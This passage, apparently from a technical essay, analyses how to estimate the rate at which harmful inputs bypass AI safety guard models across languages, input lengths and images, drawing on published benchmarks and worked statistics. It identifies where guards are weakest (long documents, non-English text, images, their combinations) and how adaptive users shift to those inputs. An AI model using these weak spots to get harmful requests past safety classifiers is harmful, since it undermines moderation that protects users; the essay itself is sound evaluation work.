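The operator can narrow the range by assuming limits on the average bypass rate in the untested strata. If that average is between 5% and 60%, the overall rate is between 5% and 38%. The 5% limit may be too high. It assumes that the guard does no better on the untested inputs, on average, than on short English text, but one guard's bypass rate fell when requests came with an image. The 60% limit may be too low for a product that receives many long reports, since the guards in *LongGuard* missed an average of 77% of unsafe passages in the longest inputs.

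The 40% share is also a guess, but it affects the overall rate less than the bypass rates do. With the bypass rates in the table, and the other three strata kept in the same proportions to one another, changing that share by 10 points moves the overall rate by only 2.6 points.

### What people send to chatbots

Public collections of conversations give some idea of the mix of inputs. *WildChat* (2024) identifies 68 languages that each appear in more than 100 user prompts in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. It also reports that languages other than English account for 7.65% of the turns in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and 22.00% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected from a public site for trying out chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025) covers 142,808 conversations from five platforms in 95 languages. English accounts for 61.8% and Japanese for 18.0%,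 and no other language reaches 3%.

The English share therefore ranges from about 62% to 92%, depending on the collection. The high Japanese figure is probably partly due to how the researchers found the conversations. WildChat has a similar weakness. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) points out that its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to data collection, so they may not represent speakers of their languages.

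Most prompts are short, but a few are very long. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) measured the opening prompts in ShareGPT. They averaged 267 tokens, or about 200 English words, and 1% were longer than 3,264 tokens, or roughly five pages. The sample excluded requests that exceeded 16,384 tokens together with their answers, so the longest prompts are missing. Alpaca's machine-written prompts averaged 18 tokens, and 99% had at most 75. A guard's false positive rate on Alpaca is therefore almost no evidence of how often it wrongly flags long inputs.

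Prompt length also varies between products. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of web-searching chatbots, found that WildChat prompts were on average ten times as long as its own. More recent traffic data also has gaps. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of requests and answers that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Its stated limitations are that it covers a single platform, excludes companies' internal systems and models run on personal computers, and infers users' locations from billing details.

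None of these figures covers attachments, so they don't show what share of inputs include an image. An operator can count images, languages and input lengths in its own logs, and those counts describe its own product better than any public collection does.

### From all traffic to harmful attempts

These figures describe all traffic, and the weights in the sum are shares of harmful attempts. The *Search Arena* comparison even used a version of WildChat with the toxic conversations removed. If stratum *h* makes up a share *t<sub>h</sub>* of the traffic, and a fraction *q<sub>h</sub>* of its inputs are harmful, its weight is

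$$w_h = \frac{t_h q_h}{\sum_k t_k q_k}$$

Suppose short English text makes up 60% of a product's traffic. If 0.4% of those inputs and 0.9% of all others are harmful, short English text accounts for 40% of harmful attempts. If the two rates are swapped, it accounts for 77%.

Estimating *q<sub>h</sub>* from the inputs a guard flags is misleading because the count leaves out the harmful inputs it misses. Suppose 40% of harmful attempts are short English texts, and a guard misses 5% of these and 60% of the rest. Short English texts then make up 61% of the correct flags. The more harmful inputs of some kind a guard misses, the rarer that kind seems to be.

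A guard's misses are hard to count in deployment because they look like ordinary traffic. A second, more careful guard doesn't solve this if it reviews only what the first one flags. *PGuard* tested this setup on a set of likely attacks. The second guard raised precision from 95.16% to 98.33%, but recall stayed at 95.16% because the missed items never reached it. User complaints don't help much either, because someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it.

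The operator can have people review a random sample of the inputs that the guard let through. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the guard misses 10% of those, about one in 10,000 of the inputs it lets through is a miss. Reviewers would have to read around 200,000 inputs to find 20 misses, and 20 is too few for separate estimates by language, length and input type. They could find more by sampling more heavily from inputs that scored just below the threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling. But this works poorly for harmful inputs that scored far below the threshold, and it doesn't help find harmful images if a text-only guard gives every image the same score.

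### Test items and real attempts

Test items are easiest to defend as realistic when they are messages that people really typed, such as those in ToxicChat. Invented items can be useful too. If they are harder to judge than real attempts, the measured bypass rate is too high, and an operator who relies on it errs on the side of caution.

Nobody knows whether a given collection is harder or easier than real attempts. In tests by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard missed none of the HarmBench items but 45% of the StrongREJECT items, and real attempts could resemble either set.

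Guards also respond differently to machine-written and real text. Like PGuard itself, the older guards in the same tests flagged far more of the supposedly harmless requests from real conversations:

| Guard | Alpaca, machine-written | WildChat, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| PolyGuard | 0.55% | 14.98% |
| WildGuard | 0.62% | 5.47% |

Some of the flagged WildChat requests may have been harmful, and these are false positive rates, not bypass rates. Still, Qwen3Guard-Gen's false positive rate is 30 times as high on real conversations as on invented requests, and its bypass rate could also differ between the two.

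Image tests have the same problem. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present an NVIDIA guard that accepts text and images. They criticise two widely used image collections, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, for relying on synthetic pictures that are often blurry. In their own human-labelled training data, 99% of the images are real photographs or text on a plain background. But they tested the guard's detection of harm in images on VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, so its average F1 of 0.81 comes from the kind of picture they consider unrealistic.

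### Untested kinds of input

The assumption that a guard treats untested inputs like tested ones has some support. Guards can apply much of what they learn to kinds of input they weren't trained on, as the experiments with left-out images and related languages showed. Singh and colleagues also report consistent results in languages outside the 12 used in training, such as Vietnamese and Russian.

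However, each of those findings comes from a test on the new kind of input. Before the test, nobody could have known which guards would transfer well. Two guards built on the same general-purpose model had almost the same bypass rate on text, but their rates differed by 54 points when the requests included images.

*SafeAtlas-VL* gives text-only guards only the text of each item. Where a guard doesn't support a test or has no comparable result, the paper sensibly leaves the entry blank instead of estimating it. An operator who needs an overall rate has to fill that gap, and can use a range based on similar guards. At the greatest length tested in *LongGuard*, bypass rates ranged from 31% to 100%. An operator whose long inputs are about that length could apply this range to the 15% of attempts in the table that are long text, which would add between 4.7 and 15 percentage points to the overall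 rate. This assumes that the operator's guard resembles the ones in the study.

### Adding up separate effects

Most studies change one feature of the input at a time, and adding up the separate effects can give an impossible bypass rate for inputs that combine several features. Suppose a guard misses 5% of short English texts, 20% of short Swahili texts, 30% of short English texts with an image and 65% of long English texts. Adding the increases of 15, 25 and 60 points to the original 5% would predict a bypass rate of 105% for long Swahili documents with images.

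Statisticians often avoid such results by working with odds, β/(1 − β). Swahili multiplies the odds of a miss by 4.75, the image by 8.14 and the length by 35.3, so the combined odds are

$$0.0526 \times 4.75 \times 8.14 \times 35.3 \approx 72$$

which is a bypass rate of about 99%. If the most difficult feature determines the result by itself, the rate is only 65%. The same four measurements fit both predictions.

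The effects of images, language and length on a guard's bypass rate probably don't add together. A text-only guard never receives an image, so the language of the words in it can't make any difference. A Swahili document usually fills the context window sooner than an English one, so language and length together may raise the bypass rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding effects is still a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about combinations, and it works if each feature causes separate failures.

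### Images and languages together

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test that combines images with multiple languages. It has 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. In about half the pairs, the harm is mainly in the text and the picture is harmless, while in the rest it is mainly in the image, which may be a picture, written words or both. The researchers translated the English texts and redrew any words in the images in the new language.

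The benchmark tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, rather than guards. The average attack success rates for 11 openly available models were:

| Where the harm mainly is | English and Chinese | The other eight languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.1% | 47.9% | +3.8 points |
| Image | 34.4% | 31.7% | −2.7 points |

Adding the separate effects of language and images gives the wrong rate, because the effect of language changes direction between text and images. The rate for English text is 44.1%. Changing the language adds 3.8 points and switching to images subtracts 9.7, which predicts 38.2% for images in the other eight languages, but the measured rate was 31.7%. For three stronger models, including Gemini 3, the same calculation predicts 37.2%, but the measured rate was 21.9%.

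The two halves of the benchmark contain different requests, which may explain some of this error. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen3-VL gave more harmful answers in the other eight languages on both halves. But Shi and colleagues found the same average pattern with a second judge.

They suspect that the models often failed to understand images with words in the other eight languages, and so gave harmless, irrelevant answers. If they're right, the results can't be applied to guards. A chat model that misreads a harmful request usually gives a useless answer, but a guard that misreads it may let it through. The same failure could therefore lower the attack success rate for chat models and raise the bypass rate for guards.

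*PGuard* gives results for guards on the same benchmark, with one F1 score for all ten languages together. If that test kept only the harmful pairs, precision is 1 and the scores translate into bypass rates:

| Guard | F1 | Implied bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.273 | 84% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.509 | 66% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.761 | 39% |
| PGuard, best version on its smaller main model | 0.788 | 35% |

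These rates are high, but they aren't broken down by language or by where the harm lies, so they can't show whether the effects add up for guards. PGuard's developers also ran the comparison.

Fewer studies cover hateful memes, where the words and the picture have to be read together. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested vision-language models with prompts in English and in the memes' own languages. One model's performance collapsed outside Chinese, which the paper attributes to the model's training data. These too were general-purpose models rather than guards.

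No published test appears to combine images, several languages and long inputs, so none seems to cover a case like the scanned 60-page report in Swahili. Singh and colleagues translated their English image data into 12 languages for training, but they tested images and languages on separate datasets. Their guard accepts only one image at a time, and they exclude multi-page documents from its scope. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.97 for its own guard on safety risks in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but it tests several languages separately. *SingGuard* covers images and several languages, but its multilingual tests contain only text.

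### Users who change what they send

The weighted sum treats the mix of harmful attempts as fixed, which is reasonable for many users. A person in distress who asks about suicide isn't trying to get around a guard, and someone who uploads a document may not know it contains anything harmful. Other people ask once, get refused and give up. *Omni-UBench* (Wang et al.) describes harmful requests without any attack technique as the most common in everyday use, although this description isn't based on a count.

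The assumption fails for users who notice a refusal and try another kind of input. If a share *a* of harmful attempts moves to the stratum with the highest bypass rate, the overall rate becomes

$$(1 - a)\sum_h w_h \beta_h + a \max_h \beta_h$$

In the hypothetical product, the guard model is weakest on long text, where 60% of attempts bypass it. If a fifth of all attempts shift to long text, the overall bypass rate rises from 20.75% to 28.6%. If all of them shift, it rises to 60%. Repeated attempts would further raise a user's chance of at least one bypass.

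Improving the guard model on long text therefore helps more than improving it on short English text. Cutting the bypass rate on long text from 60% to 30% lowers the average by 4.5 points and halves the rate for users who have switched to long text. Cutting the rate on short English text from 5% to 1% lowers the average by 1.6 points and doesn't change the rate for those users.

The highest bypass rate for any stratum probably overstates what users who adapt achieve. They have to find the stratum where the guard is weakest, and if the main model handles that kind of input poorly, they may get past the guard and still receive nothing useful. Their best choice is the stratum with the highest product of the guard's bypass rate and the rate at which the main model gives harmful answers to the missed requests, which may not be the stratum where the guard is weakest.

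Tests with a fixed list of items, such as the attack collections in *PGuard*, can't measure how far people adapt.

### The cost of covering every stratum

Since any untested stratum could be the weak one, the safest plan is to test them all. If a guard's true bypass rate in a stratum is *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent harmful items is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses:

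$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a guard model misses none of 300 harmful items in a stratum, the operator can be 95% confident that its bypass rate there is below about 1%. Ten languages, five length ranges and two input types (with and without an image) make 100 strata, so the full test needs 30,000 harmful items. It also needs harmless items in every stratum to measure false positives.

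That number is realistic. Harsh and colleagues used 43,393 unsafe prompts, enough for 144 strata of 300 items, but all were English text. Lingua-SafetyBench has at least 1,648 items for each combination of language and image type.

Labour is a bigger obstacle. Shi and colleagues discarded 45,000 of their 145,440 candidate items for quality problems and corrected another 18,563 by hand, with at least two people reviewing each item. Long documents would take far more work. If the longest of the five length ranges consists of 60-page reports, they make up 20 of the 100 strata. At the six hours per report estimated earlier, labelling those 6,000 reports would take 36,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

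Even a guard with a true bypass rate of 0.1% in every stratum will miss at least one item in about 26 of the 100 strata, and one miss in 300 items raises a stratum's upper limit to about 1.6%. Each limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the operator can't be 95% confident in all 100 limits at once. That would take about 760 items per stratum, or 76,000 in total.

Estimating the overall rate is much cheaper. Suppose the operator tests only 50 randomly chosen harmful inputs from each of the four strata in the invented product. The standard error of the weighted sum is

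$$\sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{\beta_h(1 - \beta_h)}{50}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

If the measured rates matched those in the table, the 200 items would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 26%, far narrower than the 2% to 62% range that follows from the English test alone. The calculation assumes that the weights are correct and that the items are a fair sample of real attempts. A fair sample has to include harmful inputs that the guard missed, which are hard to find. The interval is also a poor guide to the bypass rate among users who adapt, because a broad stratum such as "anything with an image" can contain a narrower one where the guard performs much worse.

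### Whether rankings carry over

People often reply that the best guard on a standard test will also be the best on other kinds of input, even though bypass rates may change. If so, an operator who only has to choose between guards could ignore most of these problems.

The results in *PGuard* give this reply a fair trial for languages. They include eight older guards with scores on six general text collections, one of which is ToxicChat, and on PolyGuardPrompts, the translated collection in 17 languages. NExT-Guard, GradSafe and SIREN use the internal signals of a main model, and the others are separate guard models. The figures are F1 scores on requests:

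| Guard | ToxicChat | Average of six text collections | PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.705 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| PolyGuard | 0.677 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.636 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| WildGuard | 0.651 | 0.810 | 0.726 |
| NExT-Guard | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.753 |
| GradSafe | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.305 |
| SIREN | 0.610 | 0.741 | 0.360 |

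A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the guards in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation between the six-collection average and PolyGuardPrompts is 0.80, so the two rankings are fairly similar. The correlation between ToxicChat alone and PolyGuardPrompts is −0.07. An operator who chose by ToxicChat would prefer GradSafe to WildGuard, although GradSafe's score on PolyGuardPrompts is less than half of WildGuard's. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight guards.

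The gaps between guards carry over to other tests less well than their order does. WildGuard scores almost the same as Qwen3Guard-Gen on the six collections but 14 points lower on PolyGuardPrompts. An operator who saw only the smaller gap might reasonably choose WildGuard if it were cheaper to run.

Guard rankings from tests on short text may not hold for other inputs. Chen and colleagues found that WildGuard fell from fourth place to second-last as inputs grew longer. The ranking of guards on text can also reverse on images.

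When one guard is better in some strata and worse in others, the choice depends on the mix of harmful attempts. Suppose guard A misses 5% of harmful short English texts and 50% of everything else, while guard B misses 10% and 30%. If *w* is the share of harmful attempts that are short English text, the two guards' overall rates are equal when

$$5w + 50(1 - w) = 10w + 30(1 - w) \quad \Rightarrow \quad w = 0.8$$

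Guard A outperforms Guard B on every test of short English text, but it is the better choice only if such text makes up more than 80% of harmful attempts. If the share is 40%, A misses 32% of harmful attempts and B misses 22%.
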